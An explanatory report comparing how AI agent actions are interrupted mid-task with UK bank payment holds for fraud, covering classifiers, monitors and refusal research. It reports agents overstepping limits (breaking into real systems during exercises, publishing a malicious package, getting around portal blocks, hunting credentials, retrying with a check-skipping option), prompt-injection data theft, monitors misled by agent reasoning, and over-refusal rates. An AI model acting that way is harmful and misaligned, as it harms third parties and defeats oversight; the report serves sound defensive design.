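# Interrupting harmful AI agent actions during execution, with evidence from bank payment holds

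## What it means to interrupt an agent mid-task, and why banks are the comparison

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a multi-step task by operating other programs. It may search a mailbox, edit files, run commands or send a payment. Developers can try to keep an agent from doing harm by training the model to decline harmful requests before it starts the task (a *refusal*). They can also let the task begin and add controls that stop a particular action shortly before it takes effect.

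Anyone who builds or supervises agents has to decide how much to rely on each approach. Banks have faced a similar decision for years. A payment instruction usually looks the same whether or not a fraudster has talked the customer into it, so banks have put warnings, checks and holds between the instruction and the payment. These measures interrupt actions that the customer validly authorised, and a control on an agent has to do much the same.

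### One job, from request to effect

Suppose a developer at a small company tells an agent to clear out the old code branches and pay this month's invoice from the hosting firm. A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Developers usually manage repositories with git, keeping one copy on their own machines and sharing another on a server, so a branch can exist in either place or both. The invoice is a PDF in the developer's mailbox, for £2,400, with an account number at the bottom.

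The language model inside an agent only writes text and cannot delete or pay anything on its own, as Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model input, reads its replies, carries out the actions they specify and returns the results, repeating this until the work is done. A *tool call* is a single operation that the agent requests from other software, such as deleting a branch. Joshi calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision" because ordinary code determines whether the deletion happens. All interruption of agents takes place between the request and its effect.

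An *interruption point* is a place in an agent's run where something can halt an action before it takes effect. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, identifies seven points at which a control can observe the run and intervene, from the forming of a plan to the sealing of an audit record. With the original request added at the front and the audit record left off, they fit the example like this:

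| Moment | In the example | What a stop there does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer types the instruction | Nothing runs at all |
| Plan | The model writes out its intended steps | A reviewer sees the whole plan before any of it runs |
| Reading | The harness fetches the branch list, the email and the invoice | A control can keep a suspect document away from the model |
| Choice of tool | The model picks the delete command and the payment tool | A control can withhold either tool |
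| Details | The model fills in six branch names, an account number and £2,400 | A control can compare the details with the request, or correct them |
| Commit | The deletion goes to the shared server, the payment to the central payment system | This is the last stop that leaves nothing to repair |
| Result | The server and the bank report back | A control can prevent later steps, but the deletion and the payment stand |

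A control can drop an action before the commit, but afterwards, as Tallam points out, somebody has to compensate for its effect. Most existing controls sit at the commit because the tool call passes through a programming interface there that developers can guard. However, a control at that point has the least information about what the agent was going to do with the action. The agent's plan reveals more, and sooner, but most current agent software gives a control few explicit ways to inspect it.

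The agent repeats the sequence from reading to result as it works, so even this short job passes a commit at least twice. Reading generally leaves little to undo. According to Joshi, a common arrangement lets read-only calls start before the model has finished its reply, while anything that changes a file or needs approval waits.

### The kinds of stop

A *confirmation prompt* is a request that a person approve or reject a specific action before it runs, for example "Delete these six branches from the shared server?" Joshi separates watched work, where somebody is there to answer questions, from unwatched work. An agent that runs overnight on a schedule has nobody to answer its prompts, so its designer has to decide beforehand whether an unanswered prompt means yes, no or wait.

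A *block* is a decision that the action will not run. It can come from a fixed rule, such as one that agents never delete anything on the shared server, or from an *action classifier*, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. The job can continue after a block. The harness can report the denial to the model, and the agent can leave the branches alone and go on to the invoice.

Delays and holds both make an action wait, but they differ in what happens if nobody does anything. A *delay* is a fixed waiting time after which the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Suppose the payment tool messages the developer and waits an hour. If the developer is asleep, the money goes out. A *hold* suspends the action until a check is complete or a time limit runs out. If the tool instead waits until someone has phoned the hosting firm to confirm the account number, the money stays where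 it is while the developer sleeps, at least until the time limit.

So a delay protects only a user who notices in time. A hold depends less on the user, but someone or something must carry out the check, and there must be a rule for what happens when time runs out. Tallam defines two operations with different timeout rules. A "pause" lets the action resume once a condition is met or a timeout has passed. A "defer" sends the action back for a fresh decision if the deadline passes first. If the account number belongs to a fraudster and the phone call never takes place, a paused payment still goes through after the timeout, while a deferred payment gets a new decision that could stop it.

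British payments include both delays and holds. *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), a guide to the UK's real-time payment system from its operator, Pay.UK, describes forward-dated payments, which a customer sets up now for a later date. This works as a delay because the bank may cancel the payment at the customer's request before sending it. Otherwise, the payment goes out on the chosen date. The guide also allows banks to hold a small percentage of immediate payments while they investigate possible fraud or money laundering.

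In *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, HM Treasury gave banks a power to "delay" a payment that the customer has authorised. Despite the name, this is a hold, because the outcome depends on the bank's enquiries. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it received the order. It may then hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the payer or another relevant party, and never beyond the end of the fourth business day after receipt. Unless the law forbids it, the bank must tell the payer about the hold, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do.

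*Reversal* means undoing an effect that has already happened, and some definitions of interruption include it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point. It assigns responsibility for reverting the agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. It helps to keep reversal separate from the stops because it is a new action and can itself fail. For example, when a receiving bank sends back a fraudulent Faster Payment, it makes a new payment that refers to the original.

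Developers can sometimes restore a deleted Git branch using Git's log of where each branch pointed. By default, log entries for work that no branch leads to any longer expire after 30 days, as the programming school Boot.dev explains in *git reflog*. The log also stays on the machine where Git recorded it, so recovering a branch deleted from the shared server may depend on whether somebody's own copy still contains the lost work. Tallam proposes sorting actions in advance by whether someone can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group, which includes sending an email.

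Switching off the whole agent reverses nothing either. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running systems, lists at least six places where someone can stop an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, their processors and the power supply. Each halt is partial. If the provider stops the model from writing, tool calls it has already issued may still run. If the company that deployed the agent cuts off one tool, the program may retry or reach the same result through another. Even a power cut doesn't undo sent messages, completed payments or the developer's lost branches, and it may destroy the logs that investigators would need.

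### False stops, misses and the base rate

A control that judges actions can make two kinds of error. In a *false stop*, it interrupts a legitimate action, such as paying a hosting firm's genuine invoice. In a *miss*, it lets a harmful action through, such as deleting a branch where a colleague kept unfinished work.

The usual rates for these errors have different denominators. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an action classifier for its coding agent and reports two such rates. The false positive rate is the share of benign actions that the classifier blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows.

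Predicting what a user will experience from these rates also requires the *base rate*, the share of all actions or payments that are harmful. In an invented example, an agent performs 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The classifier misses 2 of the 10 and wrongly stops 1 in every 100 of the harmless actions. It therefore makes 8 correct stops and about 100 false ones, even though both of its error rates might look acceptable. Banks have the same problem, since most of the payments they handle are legitimate.

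### Authorised push payment fraud

In *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, a criminal deceives the victim into sending the money themselves. The payer starts a push payment by instructing their bank to send money, whereas the payee starts a direct debit or card payment. The Financial Conduct Authority's glossary definition of APP fraud covers payers who are deceived into paying someone other than the person they meant to pay, and payers who pay the intended person for a purpose that turns out to be fraudulent, such as an investment that does not exist. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), APP scams cost UK consumers £460 million in 2023.

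The invoice in the example could easily become a case of the first kind. A fraudster breaks into the hosting firm's email and sends the developer a convincing invoice with a different account number. If the developer pays it by hand, the bank receives a valid instruction from its real customer, who has logged in correctly and has enough money in the account, so identity checks don't detect the fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) describes this as the bank carrying out a payment that its own customer was deceived into authorising. The harm shows only in where the money goes, which is often a mule account that receives stolen funds or moves them on for someone else. Each further transfer makes the money harder to recover.

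*Payment friction* is any warning, check, delay or hold that a bank places between a payment instruction and its execution. One example is Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name the payer typed matches the name on the receiving account.

### How far the likeness goes

An agent's action can go wrong in the same way. The branch half of the example comes from an incident Anthropic adapted from its internal log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local copies. This is *overreach*, an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. The request came from the real user, and someone who read only the request would have found nothing wrong with it. The problem was which branches the command named and which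 copy of the repository it reached. As with a payment, the effect was hard to undo once the agent had sent the command.

In both settings, fraud or misuse can also move to a channel with weaker controls, which is called *displacement*. A fraudster can steer the victim towards another way of paying, and an agent can sometimes get the same result with a different tool.

The comparison is weaker on finality. Nobody can revoke a Faster Payment after the sending bank has submitted it to the central system. The receiving bank accepts or rejects it within 10 to 15 seconds at most, as Pay.UK reports in *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025), and an acceptance is irrevocable even if the money reaches the payee's account later. A bank therefore knows exactly when it has its last chance to stop a payment and can put all its checks and delays before that point.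 An agent's run contains many such points, and they differ in kind. The developer may be able to recover a deleted branch for weeks, but can never recall the email telling the hosting firm that its money is on the way. Sometimes the harm comes only from a combination of actions. Tallam gives the case of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends something outside the company, where a control might permit either action alone but forbid the two together.

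Agents also make far more decisions per hour than people make payments. The harness Joshi built allows about 100 steps per message, and each step can include several tool calls. A customer can tolerate a four-day hold on one suspicious transfer, but an agent that waited even four minutes at every step would be unusable. Designers therefore have to be much more selective than banks about what they interrupt, or make the checks very fast.

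The third difference is in what has gone wrong. In APP fraud, a person has been deceived, and the bank's call about the payment reaches that same person. With an agent, the software may be mistaken, hijacked by instructions in a document it has read, or pursuing some other goal. The developer usually knows which branches were meant, so asking the developer can provide information the agent never had. But if the developer also believes the forged invoice, a confirmation prompt goes to someone in the same position as the bank's deceived customer, and only a check with the hosting firm would reveal the wrong account number.

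## What refusing a request can and cannot prevent

Developers have two ways to stop an agent at the request, and they can use both in the same product.

One way developers get a model to refuse harmful requests is through training. They give it many examples of such requests and reward replies that decline them, mixing in harmless requests on similar subjects that it should answer. The model learns a tendency to decline, not a list of banned topics, and the strength of that tendency can vary with the wording and setting of a request.

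The other is a separate classifier that reads the text going into the model and ends the session, or sends the request elsewhere, if it detects something dangerous. It can stop a request that the main model would have accepted. Anthropic ships Claude Fable 5 with such classifiers to block hacking. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can also answer in Fable 5's place, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes.

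### Where refusal works

Refusal works best when the harm is clear from the request itself. If someone asks a coding agent to write ransomware, there is no reason to let it start and then inspect each command. Developers have made progress in getting models to refuse such requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, according to its system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

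Refusal can also prevent harm when the answer itself is dangerous. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent needs only text, so a control that interrupts an AI system's tool calls has nothing to stop.

When a system screens requests at the start, people whose requests pass have no prompts to answer or checks to wait for during the task. However, it also turns away some legitimate requests. Sonnet 5 wrongly declined more hacking-related requests than its predecessor. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 through its index of economically useful tasks, the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of them, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. These are also false stops, although they happen before any work begins.

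### How often agents refuse harmful tasks

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. Gupta (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, built 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. Each set presented the same request as plain text, with tools available, and with both tools and an adversarial framing. Gupta checked the replies for 20 forbidden tool calls. Across five models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused as plain text led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available without the adversarial framing.

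Gupta also looked for an explanation in the models' "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with declining a request. Weaker activity along this direction predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. The AUC is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen unsafe case and a randomly chosen safe one correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. Artificially strengthening the activity almost eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed legitimate tool use or made the output worse, so increasing a model's general tendency to refuse is a poor fix.

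*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) provides similar evidence for models that handle images as well as text. It tested 11 models on three sets of harmful requests, comparing models without tools to counterparts that alternated between reasoning and tool calls.

Some agents hardly ever refuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone on misuse tasks. Several small open models, including AutoGLM-Phone and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, never refused, at the first step or later. Qwen3.5-Plus, a much larger open model, refused 2.2% of the tasks at the first step. Most commercial agents showed some awareness of openly malicious tasks, such as threats and personal attacks, but rarely reacted when an ordinary-looking action concealed the harm.

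*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite the harm in a request from those that cite only a missing tool. If an agent is asked to email a threat and replies only that it has no access to email, it has not objected to the threat and might send it once somebody connects a mailbox. A test that includes both kinds of reply in its refusal rate makes the agent look safer than it is.

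The prompts in that comparison came from AgentHarm, an older benchmark. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites it as evidence that the leading models of the time had little resistance even to basic jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) in multi-step tasks. On Agent-SafetyBench, another older benchmark, none of 16 agents scored above 60% across 2,000 test cases. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

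All these tests use requests that are harmful as a whole, but a person who means harm can divide the work into requests that each look harmless. A model that refused every harmful request could still take harmful actions when nobody had asked for anything wrong.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's account of Claude Code's auto mode lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, injected instructions and a misaligned model. The user's request can be innocent in all four cases.

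An overeager agent understands what the user wants but overreaches. One agent in Anthropic's internal log hit an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking for permission, it began searching configuration files and environment variables for other credentials that might work, although these could have belonged to a different job. When a safety check stopped a software release, another agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

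This also happens to people who have never used a coding agent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about an AI assistant whose user had made a harmless request for a place in a gym class. According to the notice (ASD, 2026), the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

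In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. A user in Anthropic's log said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

Injected instructions come from an attacker who plants them in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. Anthropic gives no logged example. However, researchers at the security firm Radware found that hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send a user's Gmail data to an attacker without the user clicking anything, according to OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025). OpenAI fixed the flaw, and nobody confirmed that attackers had used it. But OpenAI has acknowledged that developers may never fully solve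 prompt injection, according to OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025).

In the standard case, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it described auto mode. In September 2026 it described a group of real incidents as "misaligned", but the models involved were still pursuing their assigned tasks. Anthropic was worried about how much harm the models would risk to complete those tasks.

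### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic described those incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

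Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet early in its run. It had read that a user at the fictional target company would regularly install a Python package, and that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. So it set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent most of the session trying to get an account, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably scanners run by security companies. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

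Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its practice target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded the email addresses of that company's users and deleted an account. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that the website was real, but assumed that the exercise covered it.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models had mistaken the internet for a simulation. By September it had concluded that this was too generous, because the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had continued recklessly.

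Refusing the request would have prevented the unauthorised attack, but it would also have stopped the authorised exercise. When Anthropic ran the transcripts through the hacking classifiers from Fable 5 and two later models, every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), on the instructions alone. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in such tests because they flag so much of the intended work. The difference between the exercise and the attack was whose machine the model was attacking, which only became clear many hours into a run.

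In the second case, a screen would have had no reason to stop the initial request. In June 2026, an OpenAI research team had an agent look up statistics about Australia, including public spending on medicines. The agent kept running into blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it got around them, gained access to non-public files and wrote files to the internal server (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The information it reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

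### The argument for relying on interruption

Anyone who wants oversight to rest on the later stops has to accept four premises:

- Some harm is visible only in execution.
- A control can recognise it there.
- The control can stop it in time.
- Legitimate users can bear the cost.

The Medicare case is good evidence that some harm is visible only during execution. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives a general reason to expect more such cases. New sub-goals appear while an agent works and outside conditions change, so a user can't list in advance every permission the agent will need. Requests are also imprecise, and a more capable model cannot supply information that the user left out. "Fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may alter, and "read the file and follow its instructions" lets whoever wrote the file direct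 the agent.

An agent can recover some of that information by asking before it begins. Sonnet 5, for instance, tends to ask about the purpose of a requested item earlier than previous models did. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which clarifying questions raised agents' success on tasks by up to 74%. But asking only helps with gaps someone can foresee. When the gym user asked for a class, neither the user nor the assistant had any reason to discuss the waiting list.

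The strongest objection to this premise is that a well-trained model can also refuse partway through a task. If the model detects the danger when it arises and stops, harm that appears only during execution does not justify building separate controls. The phone-agent study offers some support for this objection, since it found that testing only the first step underestimates how often agents eventually refuse.

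Two of the Claude incidents also support the objection. An unreleased research model attacked several outside systems after its practice target had shut down, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in the harness kept it from exiting, and it went on to break into a third party's machine. A working exit would have been a simple safeguard in that case. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that allowed it to give up without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

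Anthropic also replayed the runs from later points to see how reliable this kind of stopping is. The researchers changed one thing at a time and let the model continue.

| Model | Change to the replayed run | Replays in which the model stopped or held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope as the latest message | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% |
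| Research model | None, starting where it had originally stopped | 5.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | About 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 100% |

The research model stopped largely by luck, since in most replays it carried on for at least another ten actions. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own continued activity outweigh an instruction it would otherwise follow. All three models were able to stop, and usually did when the researchers put the decisive fact directly in front of them. In a real run, something outside the model would have to notice that the target was out of bounds and tell the model at the right moment, which is itself a form of interruption.

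Better training makes the objection stronger. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Still, a model that does this in about a third of such runs needs something else to catch it. The objection doesn't refute the premise, because a model that declines halfway through is also responding to something the request didn't reveal. But it does show that the agent itself can stop some harmful actions.

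There is some evidence that a separate control can recognise harm the agent overlooks. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the Mythos 5 incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise this evidence, but hours of work on one assumption had got in the way, so a checker that does not share that history has an advantage.

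A monitor can be misled by reading the agent's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Auto mode's action classifier, which never sees the reasoning, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier had instructions not to block those. A monitor can therefore recognize harmful actions during execution, but not reliably, and it fails when a harmful action closely resembles permitted work.

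Nobody stopped the harm in time in either of the 2026 cases. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but the fifteen machines had already installed it. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August, about two months after it happened, and notified the Australian government on 10 September through a general mailbox. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who warned that other organisations should assume they would also miss such behaviour unless they monitor their agents while the agents are running.

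Even after a timely block, an agent may try another way to do the same thing. In the replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which auto mode usually blocked again. After three denials in a row, auto mode would have asked the user what to do. Other agents have been better at getting round blocks. Dantas and colleagues report a study of transaction-handling agents in which a control blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. In a study of household agents, monitoring during the run reduced unsafe actions by 65%. Each figure comes from one study in a narrow setting, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest rating for certainty. The transaction study does show a weakness in judging actions one by one,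 because a control can be right about nearly every action it stops and still leave the user with an unsafe result.

The evidence on how much interruptions burden users is mostly indirect. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 ask the user to approve some actions while the agent is running, so the companies behind them evidently think customers will tolerate it. But a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts, and a user who approves them all without reading loses most of the protection despite being interrupted.

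## Choosing which actions to stop and how sure to be

Most of an agent's actions need no check, either because they can't do much harm or because the user plainly asked for them. For the rest, a designer has to decide how likely harm must be before a control interrupts the action.

### Three tests for an action

*Reversibility* matters most when choosing which actions to stop, because a mistake that somebody can undo in a minute rarely justifies an interruption. If an agent spoils a file in a git repository, the developer can usually restore the last saved version, but a force-push overwrites the server's copy of a branch and may destroy the only record of other people's work. Some commands are reversible only in certain conditions. For example, "git reset --hard" throws away unsaved changes, so it does no damage if there are none. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in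 Claude Code* (2026), the company's action classifier now receives the repository's status before it evaluates a command like this.

*Reach* is whether the effect stays inside the user's own environment. A deleted draft affects one person, while an email, a payment or a change to a shared database affects people who may not know an agent is involved. Designers therefore have to define where the user's environment ends. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, auto mode by default trusts only the folder the user is working in and the servers linked to it when the session began. If the agent links a new server later, that server stays untrusted. Otherwise, the agent could link a server of its choice and then send data to it.

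The last test is whether the user authorised this particular effect, not just whether the action serves the user's goal. Auto mode treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than as authorisation. Under Anthropic's settings guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

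Authorisation can outweigh the other two tests. If a developer tells an agent to pay £2,400 to a particular account, the payment is irreversible and reaches another company, but the developer has asked for it. Stopping it achieves little unless a detail has changed or there is reason to think someone has deceived the developer.

### How Claude Code sorts actions

Auto mode applies these tests in three tiers, and most actions never reach the classifier.

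The first tier lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. It also lets through commands the user has chosen to always allow. But auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, such as permission to run any shell command or any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Narrow permissions stay in force, though a rule that allows one script may also allow a destructive option that the rule's writer never considered. Users can prevent this with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but they then wait longer for routine commands.

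The second tier allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes through version control. Everything else goes to the third tier, where the classifier judges it. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations elsewhere on the machine and starting other agents.

At launch, Anthropic gave the classifier more than twenty block rules in four groups:

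| Group | Examples of blocked actions |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting a repository's history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, installing a lasting way into the machine, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing a trust boundary | Running code copied from an outside repository, searching credential stores for usable tokens, sending data to a service the user never named |
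| Skipping review or affecting others | Releasing software to production, pushing straight to the main branch, changing shared resources or jobs the agent did not create |

The classifier has instructions to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats them as one action. A few kinds of routine work are exceptions, such as installing packages the project already lists.

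Anthropic has since divided the rules by whether a user can override them. Most are now soft rules, which the user can override by asking for the exact action. Sending data outside falls under a hard rule that no request can override, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The agent may also now push to the main branch of the repository where the user is working, although force-pushes remain blocked.

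Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything an organisation wants to rule out completely, because ordinary code enforces the rule before the classifier runs. A developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft rule, since the classifier treats both as guidance in ordinary language. But fixed rules can be too literal. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning "git push" doesn't catch the same push if the agent puts an option between the two words.

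### Sorting an office agent's actions

Block rules written for programmers are little help to someone whose agent handles email and travel. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) groups actions by consequences that anyone can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The categories are based on what a tool does, how sensitive its data are, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.

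Yan tested them on a scripted day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 11 that the user's tasks required and 7 that overreached. Three of the four categories contained both kinds. Under spending, the agent booked a $35 airport ride the user had requested, but also tried to buy a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for. Blocking all spending or allowing all of it would have got one of the two wrong. The designer can use a category to identify what sort of harm is possible, but still has to apply the authorisation test to each action.

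The same thing happens in an ordinary office. Suppose a manager asks an agent to buy lunch for twelve on Thursday from the usual caterer for up to £200, tell the team, and remove duplicate menus from the lunch folder. Here are ten things the agent might try, with a reasonable decision for each:

| Action | Category | Can someone undo it? | Who is affected? | Did the manager authorise it? | Decision |
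|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for last month's order | None | Nothing to undo | The manager | Yes, by implication | Run |
| Draft a message to the team | None | Yes | The manager | Yes | Run |
| Move the duplicate menus to the bin | Delete | Yes, until someone empties it | People who use the folder | Yes | Run |
| Send the message | Send | No | Twelve colleagues | Yes | Run |
| Order from the usual caterer for £180 | Spend | For a day or two | The caterer | Yes | Run once code has checked the name and amount |
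| Order from another caterer because the usual one is full | Spend | For a day or two | A new supplier | Only the lunch | Ask the manager |
| Pay the usual caterer's invoice, which shows a new account number | Spend | Probably not | Whoever owns the account | Only the payment | Hold until someone has phoned the caterer |
| Permanently delete last year's lunch folder | Delete | No | People who use the folder | No | Block |
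| Read colleagues' private messages to find out about allergies | Private information | No | The colleagues | No | Block |
| Upload the staff list to a public polling site | Send | No | Anyone online | No | Block |

The three spending actions lead to three different decisions, although they differ only in their details. The control therefore has to check each call's recipient and amount as well as the tool's name.

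Yan's own software worked without those details. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort tools by their names, descriptions and input formats, without reading individual calls. Yan tested it on 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult, by simulating a user who had forbidden one category at a time. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it referred its less confident answers to the user, 11% of the forbidden tools still got through without review, and unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Referring doubtful cases helped only a little because the software made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

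A control needs a record of the session to catch harm that comes only from a combination of actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a control that checks for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. The control can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or refer it for review, and it defaults to review when one of its own components fails.

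### A classifier in two stages

Once an action reaches Claude Code's third tier, the classifier can make two passes. On the first pass, it is told to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the classifier reasons through the same material at length on a second pass and makes the final decision. Most actions clear the first pass, so few need the longer one.

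The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic tried adding the agent's explanations and the results of its calls, but this made the classifier worse at catching overreach. With the tool calls alone, it missed the least overreach of any version, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested because it could not apply the authorisation test without the user's messages.

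Anthropic published these error rates at launch:

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer pass can only release actions that the first pass stopped. Of these, it released about 95% of the harmless ones, but also about one in nine of the overreaching ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false stops.

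In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. It might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as permission to force-push, or treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version reduced these misses enough to justify the other errors it caused.

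The 17% figure is a rough estimate based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only cases that an employee rejected at the time or that someone flagged later, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The figures also describe an older version of the classifier. Sonnet 5 has since replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default, and after further changes its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

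### What the base rate does to these figures

If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, and the classifier misses other kinds of harm as often as it misses overreach, the full pipeline catches about 8 of the 10 and wrongly stops 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40. The first stage alone would catch about 9 and wrongly stop about 850. Dropping the second stage would therefore catch about one more harmful action but also wrongly stop about 810 more harmless ones.

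The result depends heavily on the base rate, which a designer may know only roughly:

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Full pipeline: harmful actions caught | Full pipeline: false stops | Share of its stops that are correct | First stage alone: harmful actions caught | First stage alone: false stops | Share of its stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 0.9 | 850 | 0.1% |
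| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% | 9 | 850 | 1% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% | 93 | 840 | 10% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. As agents become better behaved, a larger share of its stops will be false, even if it works as well as before. Users may conclude that it has become worse.

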